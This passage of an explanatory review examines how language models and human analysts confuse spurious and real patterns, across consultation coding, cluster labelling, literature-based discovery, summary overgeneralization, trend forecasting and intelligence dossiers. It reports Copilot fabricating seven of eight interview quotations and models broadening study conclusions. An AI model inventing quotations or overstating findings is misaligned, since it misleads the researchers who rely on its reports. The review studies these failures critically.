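F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall)

If Consult assigns only theme A to a response and the reviewer adds theme C, precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 2/3. F1 averaged 0.76 over all responses, and reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of them. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers had an F1 of 0.81 when compared with each other and chose identical themes 62% of the time, so Makinson and colleagues conclude that Consult differs from a person about as much as people differ from one another.

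That comparison probably makes Consult look a little better than it is. The Scottish reviewers saw its choices already ticked, which made them easy to leave unchanged, and spent a median of 23 seconds on each response.

The published counts for one question make it possible to see how much the reviewers changed.

| Theme (Question 2) | Consult's count | Removed by reviewers | Added by reviewers | Final count |
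|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 84 | 16 | 250 |
| B | 277 | 18 | 70 | 329 |
| C | 109 | 2 | 35 | 142 |
| All ten themes | 960 | 148 | 216 | 1,028 |

Reviewers removed 26% of the labels for theme A. Without the review, the theme's count would have been 27% too high and it would have ranked first instead of second. Reviewers removed only 15% of the labels across all ten themes, so the inflation was concentrated in one theme, and a manager who checked only the average would have missed it. Makinson and colleagues argue that rankings matter more than exact counts. The rankings barely changed on average, as they say, but on four of the six questions one theme moved four or five places.

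The evaluation did test for missing themes. Reviewers could mark a response "Other" if its point was not on the list, and they did so 793 times, compared with 47 for Consult. They later felt that most of the points they had marked were in Consult's first, longer list of themes, which a final step condensed. Consult and the reviewers could also mark a response "No Reason Given", which let them report no pattern in that response. Consult did this 1,086 times and the reviewers 723 times, so if anything Consult was too cautious here.

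Nobody tested whether the list contained themes that were absent from the responses. The officials who approved it saw three example responses for each theme, and later ten. These were meant to illustrate the theme, so they could show that somebody had raised it but not how many people had. The corrected counts are more reassuring. Even the smallest theme on Question 2 still had ten responses after review, so Consult had not invented any of that question's themes. A more direct test would be to add a plausible theme that nobody had raised and count how many responses Consult assigned to it. Such a test would matter more if people checked fewer responses, and the reviewers hoped to check only a share of them in future.

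### Every group gets a label

Many tools that find themes begin by sorting the documents into clusters of similar texts. A language model then reads a sample from each cluster and names the cluster. Common clustering methods will divide any collection into as many clusters as the user asks for, even if it has no natural divisions. If a user asked for two clusters of the six pump reports, such a method might well put Reports 1, 3 and 5 together because they share a sentence about a delivery. A model naming this cluster would probably call it something like "delivery-related faults".

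The usual task doesn't let the model decline to label a cluster. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (Murray, Ni and colleagues, 2025) defines labelling as a function that gives every cluster a label. In some procedures in *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (2026), the user supplies the number of clusters and the model writes one description for each. *TopicMerge* (2026) describes sampling documents from all over the cluster instead of just its centre, which should stop the label from fitting only a few typical texts. But the model is still prompted for the theme common to all of them, and if they have little in common, the easiest answer is a vaguer label.

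A label can be good even if none of its words appear in the documents. Murray and colleagues give the example "Particle physics", for a cluster whose most distinctive terms include "Higgs" and "lepton" but not "particle". The label is right, but a word search couldn't confirm it, and a wrong label would be just as hard to catch. A later section discusses labels for lists of genes drawn at random, which show what models do when a group has no common theme.

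Some recent methods do let a model reject a group. Islam (2026), in *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs*, clustered 20,000 posts from X about veganism. GPT-4o summarized the five posts nearest the centre of each cluster, then judged whether they supported the summary. For example, it rejected a cluster that combined advice on folic acid in pregnancy with insults aimed at meat eaters. Rejections and mergers reduced the number of clusters from 359 to 232, and from 37 to 36 on a smaller set of posts from Bluesky.

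This check is limited because it tests each summary against the same five posts used to produce it. Those posts are also the most likely to agree with one another, so a cluster could pass even if the posts far from its centre have little in common. After the rejections, GPT-4o gave each post the best-fitting label from the final list, so posts from rejected clusters still received a theme. Human judges accepted 78% of these labels for posts on X and 90% for posts on Bluesky.

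*Bridging the Evaluation Gap* (2025) uses a simpler prompt, in which a model rates the words that represent a topic from 1 (mostly unrelated) to 3 (a clear theme) and lists any that don't belong. A user could discard every topic that scores 1, but it is hard to know how often a model would give a 3 to words chosen at random.

*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) used an intruder test to assess its clusters as a whole. GPT-4.1 received four sentences from one cluster and one from another, and had to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 72% to 95% of the time, depending on how the researchers chose the sentences, compared with about 20% expected if the clusters were random. Scoring each cluster separately could also provide a way to filter them.

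The three pump reports would pass even a perfect intruder test, because they all mention a delivery. The test can show that a group has something in common, but not whether the shared feature explains anything or is also common in the rest of the collection.

### Whether themes are found or made

Some qualitative researchers would object to the idea of a false theme. Braun and Clarke, who now call their approach reflexive thematic analysis, treat the analyst's viewpoint as a resource for interpretation rather than a bias to remove. Glessmer (2026) quotes a 2023 paper in which they "reject the notion that coding can ever be accurate". On this view, analysts construct themes rather than discover them, so two analysts can draw different themes from the same interviews without either being wrong.

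Braun and Clarke also co-wrote an open letter, *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), in which 419 researchers from 32 countries hold that such analysis requires a subjective, reflexive human being. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) reply in *Beyond Binary Positions* that a complete rejection risks closing off new methods. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the letter's main concerns but thinks they justify distinguishing AI-led from human-led analysis, not a ban.

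Much of the objection is right. If two trained reviewers choose different themes for 38% of consultation responses, a model's disagreement with one of them doesn't prove the model wrong. Analysts could also reasonably differ on whether empathy and clinical information belong in one theme or two, but not on how many parents mentioned money. An analyst may reasonably build a theme around a single cardiac arrest, as long as nobody presents it as what parents generally feel. If a theme implies who said something, or how many did, checking the transcripts can show that it is false.

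Quotations are the easiest thing to check. De Paoli's *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) describes a test led by Jowsey, in which Microsoft's Copilot analysed interviews with 12 parents and 21 practitioners in September 2024. Copilot fabricated seven of its eight quotations and altered the other. All eight of its themes were about parents. De Paoli objects that the test gave Copilot every transcript and every phase of the analysis in a single prompt, and argues that smaller amounts of text and separate steps would have produced much better results. Martinez Montes and colleagues also had trouble with invented passages at first, so they made the model give the interview and line number for each passage and checked them against the transcripts. This check is sensible and takes little work, though it would probably not have caught the money theme.

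Counts reveal more false patterns, provided they are counts of people rather than of codes or passages, which give extra weight to whoever talks most. Yi and colleagues recommend reporting how many participants each theme represents, and that figure alone would have exposed the money theme. It also helps to know whether the interviewer raised the subject, because a worry about costs is better supported when 20 parents bring them up themselves than when 20 answer a question about them.

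The best test of the theme about relief would have been a search for contrary passages. Searching only for passages about relief will turn up the families who felt it, but also asking how other parents reacted to the diagnosis will show that most were anxious.

Stability across runs is less useful than it sounds. Yi and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with different random settings or on resampled data. Suppose a theme rests on just one of the nine focus groups, and the model reports it whenever that transcript is present. Drawing nine transcripts at random, with repeats allowed, leaves that one out with probability

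(8/9)^9 ≈ 0.35.

The theme would therefore disappear in about a third of the runs, which is a useful warning. If three groups each contained one parent who mentioned money, all three groups would be missing from only about 3% of the runs, or (6/9)^9, and the theme would look reliable even though only three of the 42 parents had raised it. Repeating the analysis also can't remove errors caused by the prompt. If one of TopicGPT's own examples caused agriculture to appear as a topic among the mathematics problems, it would probably do so in every run.

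## Literature reviews and predictions of research trends

Researchers often read many papers hoping to learn something that no single paper contains. A real discovery of this kind can look much like a false pattern at first, because in both cases the cited facts are true and no source connects them. Researchers can sometimes tell the two apart through later experiments.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

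The best-known success came in 1986, decades before language models, when Don Swanson of the University of Chicago's library school proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder that restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes. Swanson had compared the titles of papers on the two subjects by hand, according to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*. Papers on Raynaud's reported that patients tend to have viscous blood and platelets that clump, and papers on fish oil reported that one of its fatty acids reduces both problems.

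Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, give the general form of the inference. If one literature shows that A influences B, and another shows B influences C, then A might influence C. Here A is fish oil, B is blood viscosity and C is Raynaud's. They also look for literatures that don't cite each other and that no other paper cites together, because the link may then have gone unnoticed. In 1988 Swanson used the same reasoning to connect magnesium deficiency with migraine through eleven Bs. One was spreading depression, a wave of reduced activity in the cortex that magnesium can inhibit and that may play a part in migraine.

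DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, then tested the fish oil idea on 32 patients, randomly assigning them to capsules of fish oil or olive oil. In the fish-oil group, the median time before cold brought on an attack rose from 31 minutes to 47 after six weeks. The benefit appeared only in primary Raynaud's, the form that no other disease causes. Among those patients, five of 11 on fish oil stopped having attacks in the test, compared with one of nine on olive oil.

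In a letter about the trial, Swanson took it as support for the whole method. But the trial was small. If six of those 20 patients were going to improve anyway, at least five of them would be in the fish-oil group by chance about 12% of the time. Other measurements, such as blood pressure in chilled fingers, also favoured fish oil, but few people followed up the result. A 2004 search found only five papers that mentioned both fish oil and Raynaud's. Three were about text mining, one was this trial, and the last found no significant effect in patients whose Raynaud's came with a blood disorder.

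Magnesium attracted more interest. By 1996, more than 12 research groups had reported either a magnesium deficiency in migraine or an improvement when patients took supplements, though this count includes only favourable reports.

### Why linked papers yield so many candidates

The 2004 search comes from *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (Wren, 2004), which also shows how many rival candidates Swanson's method produces. Wren treated two things as associated if any paper's title or abstract mentioned both. In 12.9 million medical records, this gave nearly 11 million associations among 112,805 genes, diseases, drugs and other objects, or about 193 for each object. If each of a disease's 193 associates has 193 of its own, about 37,000 chains of the form A-B-C start from the disease. The true figure is probably higher, because some terms link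 to almost everything, such as "blood", which occurs in 17.5% of the records.

When Wren ranked everything connected to Raynaud's by the number of shared intermediate terms (Bs), fish oil came 1,025th. Magnesium came 166th for migraine. A score designed to favour more specific links ranked them even lower, at 1,512th and 458th. These lists used papers up to 2003 and included associations that doctors already knew about, so they don't show exactly where fish oil would have ranked in 1986. But a researcher working down either list would have gone through many other candidates before reaching fish oil or magnesium.

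Wren also built a network from ordinary dictionary words, in which links should mean nothing. Pairs of words with few links in common had the highest average scores and the widest spread, so a high score that depends on only a few links is weak evidence. Later researchers did a similar test by shuffling data tables to see what their methods found in noise.

Even if both links in a chain are true, the conclusion may not follow. Paracetamol lowers fever, and malaria causes fever, but paracetamol doesn't cure malaria. Chains can also contradict direct evidence. Clinical studies suggested that the painkiller indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's disease, but one of the indirect links Swanson and Smalheiser found suggested it would worsen patients' thinking. They presented such links as suggestions worth investigating and thought that recognizing a meaningful one took considerable expertise.

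A language model can write a chain like this in seconds. The reader sees only that chain, and none of the thousands of alternatives, like someone reading the report of the analyst who noticed the rented vans after going through all the files.

### Findings that lose their limits

The links in a chain also depend on the accuracy of the summaries they come from. If a paper found that a treatment worked in one group of patients for six weeks, and the summary omits the group and the duration, the treatment will appear to connect with far more than it should.

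In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested how often models broaden findings in this way. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, mostly of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals. Coders marked a text as generalized if at least one conclusion made a claim about a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), stated a result in the present tense, or made a recommendation. For example, one paper reported that two particular doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

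Of the 100 medical abstracts, 80 had no generalized conclusion. For each model, the table shows the percentage of those 80 whose summaries added one, calculated from Peters and Chin-Yee's counts.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbids inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 91 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 60 | 76 |
| DeepSeek | 36 | 84 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 33 | not tested |
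| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 10 |

Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the overall odds of a generalized conclusion. Most models got worse, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies may make them more likely, just as telling people not to think of something makes them think of it, but they didn't test this. A simpler explanation is that a model asked for accuracy may write a longer summary, which has more chances to include a broad sentence, and one such sentence is enough for the summary to count as generalized. Setting the temperature (the randomness of the model's word choice) to zero instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%.

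For 100 full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts generalized about as often as the articles did. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times higher in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek than in the experts' summaries. The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference because odds are not probabilities. If half of the experts' summaries had a generalized conclusion, for example, 83% of the models' summaries would. Journal Watch is also a demanding comparison, since university press offices have more reason to exaggerate. The test on full articles did not include Claude.

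Many of these changes are mild. Turning "was associated" into "is associated" counts as a generalization, and the coders did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim. Recommendations that the paper had not made are more worrying, but the four older models added them to at most 3% of summaries after a plain request. Newer models have replaced all ten, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the study with the newer ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that models may overrate the credibility of unquantified claims, a possible cause that could persist in newer models. When DeepSeek-V3.1 rated scientific conclusions, it often justified its ratings by citing established knowledge or consensus.

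### How broad summaries create a false consensus

Suppose a model reviews four hypothetical trials of a sleeping pill. The pill helped nursing-home residents for two weeks, shift workers at a high dose, and women recovering from surgery, but it didn't help healthy students. If the model first summarizes each paper separately, three of its summaries may say only that the pill improves sleep. When it merges them, it will probably write that most studies agree that the pill improves sleep.

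No two of those trials tested the same thing, so each result still depends on a single trial. The trials appear to agree only because the summaries left out the details that differed between them. The same widening turned a rented van and a borrowed car into "a vehicle belonging to someone else", but here it happens before the model compares the documents.

A large review may not average out these errors, because a model can broaden claims more often than it narrows them. After a plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 60% of the abstracts it could have broadened and narrowed only 15% of those it could have narrowed. At that rate, about six of ten restricted papers would be summarized as broad claims before the model combined them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rates were 18% and 15%, which looks more like noise than bias, although only 20 abstracts were broad enough to narrow. Peters and Chin-Yee tested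 one paper at a time, so a false consensus across papers is an inference from their results, but it is hard to see what would prevent it.

### Wrong citations and wrong conclusions

Citations are the easiest part of a machine-written literature review to check. *HiSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of scientific tasks, scored reviews by general-purpose models and specialized research tools on the quality of their content and on whether their references could be verified. Model judges gave the content between 89% and almost 100%. The references did much worse, and in general-purpose models 81% of the unverifiable ones were fabrications, meaning realistic citations of papers that don't exist. (That is a share of the unverifiable references, not of all references.)

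Neither score measures what share of a review's claims about the literature as a whole are unsupported. A review of the sleeping pill could invent a fifth paper and still describe the evidence correctly. It could also cite the four real trials, report each one accurately, and wrongly conclude that the pill works for people in general. A librarian could discover the invented paper in a minute, but discovering the wrong conclusion would require reading all four trials and probably looking for others that the review left out. A high content score is weak evidence that a person or model judge has done that. In *HiSciBench*'s tests of data-driven discovery, GPT-5 had the highest success rate, at only 25%.

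Evaluating the conclusions would require comparing each sentence about the field ("most studies agree...", "research is moving towards...") with all the relevant papers. This takes a lot of work when experts have to decide what the papers jointly show. Predictions about a field are easier to check in one respect, because they can be compared with the papers published over the next few years.

### BackTrend

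Horizon scanning, the work of watching for new technologies or diseases, relies on weak signals. For *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot in April 2024 what kinds of weak signal warn of an outbreak. Its list included emergency department visits for fever. Copilot gave a practically identical answer when they asked what might predict the spread of a disease beyond the first outbreak. Advice that fits both questions is trivially true, and no later event could prove it wrong.

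In *BackTrend*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask for predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. They started with 25 topics in artificial intelligence that were well established by 2024, according to a report from the European Union's Joint Research Centre, and worked backward to find the lines of research that preceded each one. They call these lines "weak signals", but "precursors" is clearer because each is a whole research direction rather than a single piece of evidence.

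A GPT model extracted up to two candidate directions from the abstract of each paper published between 2019 and 2023, and a program merged the near-duplicates. The program then calculated how common each candidate was in each year:

frequency = papers supporting the candidate / all papers on the topic that year

To qualify, a candidate had to start at a low frequency, grow roughly exponentially, keep growing until 2023, and then reach a frequency in 2024 at least 1.2 times its earlier peak. For 2024, the program counted papers that cited the candidate's early papers, because a direction often changes its name as it matures. This is sensible, but a passing citation is easier to get than a mention in an abstract, so the 2024 requirement is probably easier to meet than it sounds.

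Retrieval-augmented language models, which look up documents before they answer, are a typical precursor of the topic "large language models". Their frequency, relative to a value of 1 in 2023, was 0.03 in 2019, 0.45 in 2022 and 2.95 in 2024. Of 133,426 candidate precursors, 125 passed all the tests, and two of the researchers kept 66 of those after checking them by hand. These 66 belong to 18 of the 25 topics.

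Each system received the name of a topic and had to list its precursors from 2019 to 2023, with separate requests for research problems and methods. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, counted an answer as correct only if it named the same specific direction as a precursor on the list. The seven systems included GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-R1 and two deep-research agents, which search the literature over many steps before answering. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest F1 score, 10.1%, and GPT-5.4 scored 5.7%. DeepSeek-R1's first ten answers covered 18.5% of the precursors, and no other system's covered more than 14.4%. Stronger models have appeared since these tests.

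Searching more helped only up to a point. The agent Tongyi DeepResearch scored 4.9% without any searches, 7.9% with up to eight rounds of searching and 5.6% with no limit.

Most wrong answers were close to the right subject. For "trustworthy AI", the precursors concerned people's trust in AI, such as how to measure it and when relying on AI is appropriate. GPT-5.4 listed 13 technical problems, including how to calibrate a model's confidence in its own answers, and none matched the precursors. For "large language models", it found two of the five precursors but ranked them tenth and eleventh. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the systems can identify the right general area but can't distinguish the directions that later mattered from similar ones that didn't.

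An answer that matches nothing on the list may still be reasonable. Without seeing the list, one annotator judged 57% of 100 unmatched answers to be defensible precursors, and the other judged 49% to be. Roughly half were therefore unsupported even by this more generous standard. This figure covers only unmatched answers from one field, but it is more informative about the reliability of syntheses than a count of fake citations.

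### A request for at least ten answers

The prompt required every system to give at least ten precursors "unless you genuinely cannot name that many". The 30 requests have only 66 real precursors in total, an average of 2.2 each, and 16 requests have just one. A system that found every real precursor but gave ten distinct answers each time would therefore have 78% of its answers marked wrong and an average F1 of about 33%. The best score of 10.1% looks less poor against that ceiling. Coverage is better evidence of poor performance because extra wrong answers do not directly lower it, and even the best system missed more than four-fifths of the precursors.

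The effect on false alarms is greater. Zhou and colleagues also tested every system on the seven topics without precursors. The systems named between three and 13 precursors in response to every request, about six on average. Taken at face value, that is a false alarm rate of 100%. These requests do not affect the main scores, because F1 is undefined when there are no precursors to find.

The prompt also contributed to this result. It asks which precursors emerged, which implies that there were some, and sets a target of ten. The exception lets a model give a shorter list, and an average of six suggests that the systems often did so, but nothing in the prompt says that an empty list is acceptable. Belem and colleagues' absent-topic test did include a no-pattern option, and every model abstained at least some of the time. That test used a different task and older models, so the gap can't be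 attributed to wording alone. Rerunning the same seven topics with permission to answer "none" would show how much of the 100% comes from the prompt.

Some of these false alarms are also quite well supported. For the topic "self-supervised CNN" (a way of training image-recognition networks), papers on contrastive pretraining grew from one in 2019 to 65 in 2023, or 11% of all papers on the topic that year. A forecaster at the end of 2023 would have had good reason to name it as a trend. By 2024 researchers had moved the method to a different kind of network, and only seven of 664 papers cited the earlier work. Another research direction failed the tests as a precursor of "federated deep learning" but passed them for the broader topic "federated machine learning". The seven topics lack precursors that pass a particular set of tests, but some contain real trends that ended or continued elsewhere,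 so the topics are not strictly null corpora.

### What hindsight can validate

Later events can show that a prediction came true, but not that the evidence supported it at the time. In the five empty topics where no candidate passed the automatic tests, 86% to 92% of the candidates had appeared in only one year before 2024. Between 0.5% and 6% of those went on to rise, and nothing in the record up to 2023 distinguished them from the rest. A system that predicted one of these rises would have been right by luck. The prediction about contrastive pretraining, by contrast, was well supported but failed.

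How a prediction is judged also matters. A clinical trial tests whether fish oil helps patients, whereas a rise in citations shows only that researchers became interested in a topic. Publishing a prediction can create that interest by prompting people to work on it, and a prediction that nobody follows up may still be true.

Hindsight is least reliable when people select cases by their outcomes. The fish oil example is famous because the trial went well, and Swanson and Smalheiser's seven published examples do not show how many equally plausible links would have failed. BackTrend avoids some of this bias by fixing its topics in advance and keeping the seven empty ones. But each request still names a topic that became important, and a forecaster in 2023 would have had to guess that topic.

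Language models are harder to test because they may have been trained on text that reveals the outcome. The models in BackTrend were trained on text written after 2023, and for those without a search tool the only safeguard was an instruction to ignore later evidence. For the others, Zhou and colleagues removed later papers from the search results, but this doesn't remove what a model learned in training. They point out that such knowledge would raise the scores, so it can't explain the low ones. A high score would be much harder to interpret. For example, if a current model connected fish oil with Raynaud's, this would not show that it could make such a discovery, because accounts of Swanson's work have been in print for decades.

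A strict test needs a model whose training ended before the events it predicts. Alternatively, researchers can have a current model record its predictions now, including any topics for which it predicts nothing, and compare them in a few years with papers published since then, which would serve as held-out documents.

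## Intelligence dossiers with a hidden plot

An intelligence analyst who suspects an attack may have only days to decide what to do, whereas a forecaster of research trends can wait a few years to see which predictions come true. The evidence is scattered across reports, with a bank transfer in one, for example, and a rented storage unit in another. Each piece is weak evidence on its own, and many reports in the file are unrelated to any plot.

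After the attacks of September 11, 2001, critics accused American intelligence agencies of having all the pieces of the plot in their files and failing to connect them. A year later, the same agencies attributed weapons of mass destruction to Iraq that did not exist. Analysts who connect fragments more readily miss fewer real plots but see more false ones, so a fair test has to count both errors.

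### Competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, argued in 1999 that analysts are prone to confirmation bias. They settle on an explanation, look for evidence that supports it, and discount evidence that conflicts with it. His remedy was the analysis of competing hypotheses, a procedure that official handbooks in the United States and Britain recommend. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) describe the procedure in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*.

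The analyst writes every explanation that might be true across the top of a grid and rates each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation. Evidence that fits all of them equally well can't help choose between them, so the analyst discards it. The analyst then counts only the inconsistent evidence and prefers the explanation with the least. Finally, the analyst checks whether the conclusion depends on a doubtful assumption and notes what future evidence would overturn it.

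Suppose five reports in a police file each mention a different person who rented a van (the file is invented).

| Evidence | The five are planning an attack | The five are burgling houses | Five strangers are moving house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person rented a van | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Two of them gave the same phone number | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Neighbours saw all five loading sofas | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
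| Nobody reported a burglary that week | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Number of inconsistent items | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The vans, which first drew attention to these people, fit all three explanations, so the analyst can cross out that row. This protects against spurious patterns only because the list of explanations includes strangers moving house. With only the first two columns, the analyst would have had to choose between two kinds of conspiracy.

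Three explanations tie in the count, although moving house is by far the most likely. Most people who rent a van for a day are moving house or doing something similar, and a clerk's error could explain the phone number. The method includes no guidance on using such knowledge.

Dhami and colleagues tested the method on 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organisation. Half of them, chosen at random, got half a day of training in the method and were told to use it. Everyone then had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They were given 12 facts about him, such as his language, along with how common each fact was in each tribe and each tribe's share of the population. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence, the most likely tribe was the Conda, at 46%. Nine of the 25 trained analysts (36%) chose it, as did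 eight of the 24 untrained analysts who answered (33%). If they had guessed at random, about 25% would have chosen it.

Many of the trained analysts did not follow the method. Only five counted the inconsistent evidence alone, and nine reached a conclusion that didn't match their own grid. Twenty ended with at least one tie. Only three used the population shares, compared with 13 of the untrained analysts, and in this puzzle the shares were decisive. The Conda made up 30% of the population and the Acanda only 5%, with a final probability of 8%. Dividing each final probability by the population share shows how well the 12 facts fit each tribe when its size is ignored:

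Conda: 46 / 30 ≈ 1.5

Acanda: 8 / 5 = 1.6

The facts fit both tribes about equally well, but there are six times as many Conda, so they are the better answer. Like the Acanda, a terrorist plot is usually a rare explanation that fits the facts well. A later section covers how this affects the value of an alert.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), a related analysis of analysts from the same group, found that those trained in Heuer's method gave less coherent and marginally less accurate probabilities. There is more support for the bias Heuer described than for his method of reducing it. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, people's existing beliefs significantly affected how they judged new evidence. Dhami and colleagues report that this experiment had only 24 participants, and that the method reduced the bias only in those with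 no experience of analysis.

A test with half a day of training and a self-contained puzzle may understate how well the method works. Dhami and colleagues reply that the puzzle should have been easier than real work because it supplied all the evidence. They suggest considering Bayesian reasoning instead, though analysts would probably need software to help with it.

### Three training dossiers

Instructors train analysts on invented dossiers with a plot hidden among irrelevant reports. In the dossier called Sign of the Crescent, Al-Qaeda operatives are preparing three simultaneous attacks, one on a train, one on the New York Stock Exchange, and one with a radioactive bomb aboard the *Holland Queen*, a container ship bound for Boston. No single report reveals this. The reader has to work out that some names are aliases and that a payment was for stolen explosives. To connect the reports'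 mentions of Train 19 and "Crescent", the reader also has to know that Amtrak's Train 19 is called the Crescent.

In *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*, Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024) gave three such dossiers to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three open-weight models, all now outdated. They first filled the prompt with as many reports as would fit and asked for the story behind them. The models mostly summarized the reports, no matter how the researchers worded the request.

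Yousuf and colleagues then built what they call dynamic evidence trees. The model takes the reports in date order and condenses each into a short note. For every new note, a search finds earlier notes with similar content, and the model discards those it classifies as irrelevant. The program attaches the new note to the branch that holds the remaining earlier notes, and the model writes a short narrative joining everything on that branch. Each branch is a line of investigation, which can grow or join another as reports come in. At the end, the program takes the largest branch as the answer.

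This procedure cannot report that there is no plot, so it would return its largest branch even from a file of unrelated reports. The model checks only whether notes seem relevant to one another, not whether chance could have produced the overlap, so notes about five rented vans could easily become a branch.

One measure of success was each method's F1 score, described earlier, for separating relevant from irrelevant reports. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the score for calling every report relevant.

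| Dossier | Reports | Irrelevant reports | Clustering similar reports | Evidence tree | Calling every report relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the Crescent | 41 | 16 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Atlantic Storm | 111 | 46 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Manpad | 50 | 29 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

If the published F1 scores treat "relevant" as the category to be found, as is usual, the evidence tree beat this trivial strategy by only 0.04 to 0.06. Clustering did worse than it on all three dossiers. A system could score 0.81 on Sign of the Crescent by finding all 25 relevant reports and wrongly including 12 of the 16 irrelevant ones.

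The evidence tree's narrative for that dossier was mainly a list of suspicious facts. It included parcels of "Home Made Candies" sent to officials in Seattle, which have no obvious link to any of the three attacks. It mentioned the *Holland Queen* and when the ship would arrive, but none of the versions Yousuf and colleagues tried raised the possibility that the cargo might be dangerous. They stress this missed connection more than any other failure.

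Yousuf and colleagues also tried a much smaller problem, in which they described two people and asked about a connection. Models suggested one because the names were similar, but no longer did so when two more people were added. Yousuf and colleagues regard the guess as the kind of imagination an analyst needs. It would be a good guess in Sign of the Crescent, where the terrorists use aliases, but a spurious pattern in a file about four unrelated people.

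Narrative quality was even harder to score than the sorting. One automatic similarity measure gave a narrative for Atlantic Storm 0.81 against both the correct solution and the solution to Manpad. Random text scored 0.79. GPT-4, acting as a judge, gave the evidence tree's narrative for Manpad one out of seven for relevance but four out of seven for thoughtfulness.

Every one of these dossiers contains a plot, so nobody can compute a false alarm rate from them. Letting irrelevant reports into the story is a related error, but it doesn't show whether a model would invent a plot if there were none. (An experiment on how models rate conspiracies, in the section on psychological tests, returns to this error.)

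Deleting the relevant reports from each dossier would be an easy way to make a rough null corpus. That would leave 16 reports from Sign of the Crescent, 46 from Atlantic Storm and 29 from Manpad, and any plot that a model found among them would be a false alarm. These reports were presumably chosen to look suspicious, which would make the test demanding but fairly realistic. But three dossiers are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate reliably, and current models may have read the solutions in training, because the exercises are popular in courses and competitions. A proper test would need many new dossiers, some with plots and some without.

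Models have also changed a great deal since 2024. Yousuf and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did substantially better in preliminary tests. But a model that guesses more readily could invent more plots as well as find more real ones, and tests with these dossiers would measure only the improvement.

### Hypotheses before the conclusion

Newer models are good at producing hypotheses that people and other models like. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 of them on 988 cases from six fields. Three of the fields are scientific (biomedicine, machine learning and social science), and the other three (company finance, computer failures and accident investigation) are closer to an intelligence analyst's work.

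Each case starts from a finished document, such as an official report on a transport accident. A program built on GPT-5.4 turns it back into an open case, keeping the timeline, instrument readings and physical evidence but removing the probable cause. A second program checks that the answer hasn't leaked into the case. The model under test then proposes one explanation in the scientific fields, or any number in the others, and gives its grounds for each.

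A model judge, Seed 2.0 Pro, compares two sets of hypotheses for the same case and picks the better one. There is no answer key, because a good hypothesis may be one that the original experts never considered. The judge considers how well the evidence supports each hypothesis and, where several are allowed, how many different directions they cover. It judges every pair twice, with the order reversed, in case it favours whichever set comes first. A formula converts the results into chess-style ratings, starting from 1,500.

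Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest ratings, about 1,650, followed by GPT-5.4 with 1,631. Stronger models have appeared since. The hypotheses drawn from the original expert documents were also rated, with their source hidden from the judge, and came fourth with 1,591. A second model judge ranked them seventh. Human experts made 1,500 comparisons and ranked the models in much the same order as the main judge, though agreement was weaker in biomedicine.

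These ratings measure which hypotheses a reader prefers, and the preferred hypothesis can be false. In accident investigation, for example, the expert hypotheses presumably include the investigators' conclusions about what happened, yet both judges rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's hypotheses higher. That preference may be reasonable at an early stage, when a wrong idea does little harm if somebody then tests it. It becomes dangerous when an analyst with a deadline treats the most appealing hypothesis as a finding.

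Scoring hypotheses directly would be no better than comparing them at detecting unsupported ideas. When the main judge scored them from one to five, at least 95% of its scores in the scientific fields were four or above.

Zhong and colleagues also let the models use 12 structured techniques taken from intelligence analysis, including the analysis of competing hypotheses. The effects ranged from a gain of 88 points for Kimi K2.5 to a loss of 58 for Claude Opus 4.6, and averaged almost exactly zero across all 15 models. In the published ratings, the techniques raised the scores of 11 of the 15 models in finance, computer failures and accident investigation taken together, but lowered the scores of 12 in the three scientific fields.

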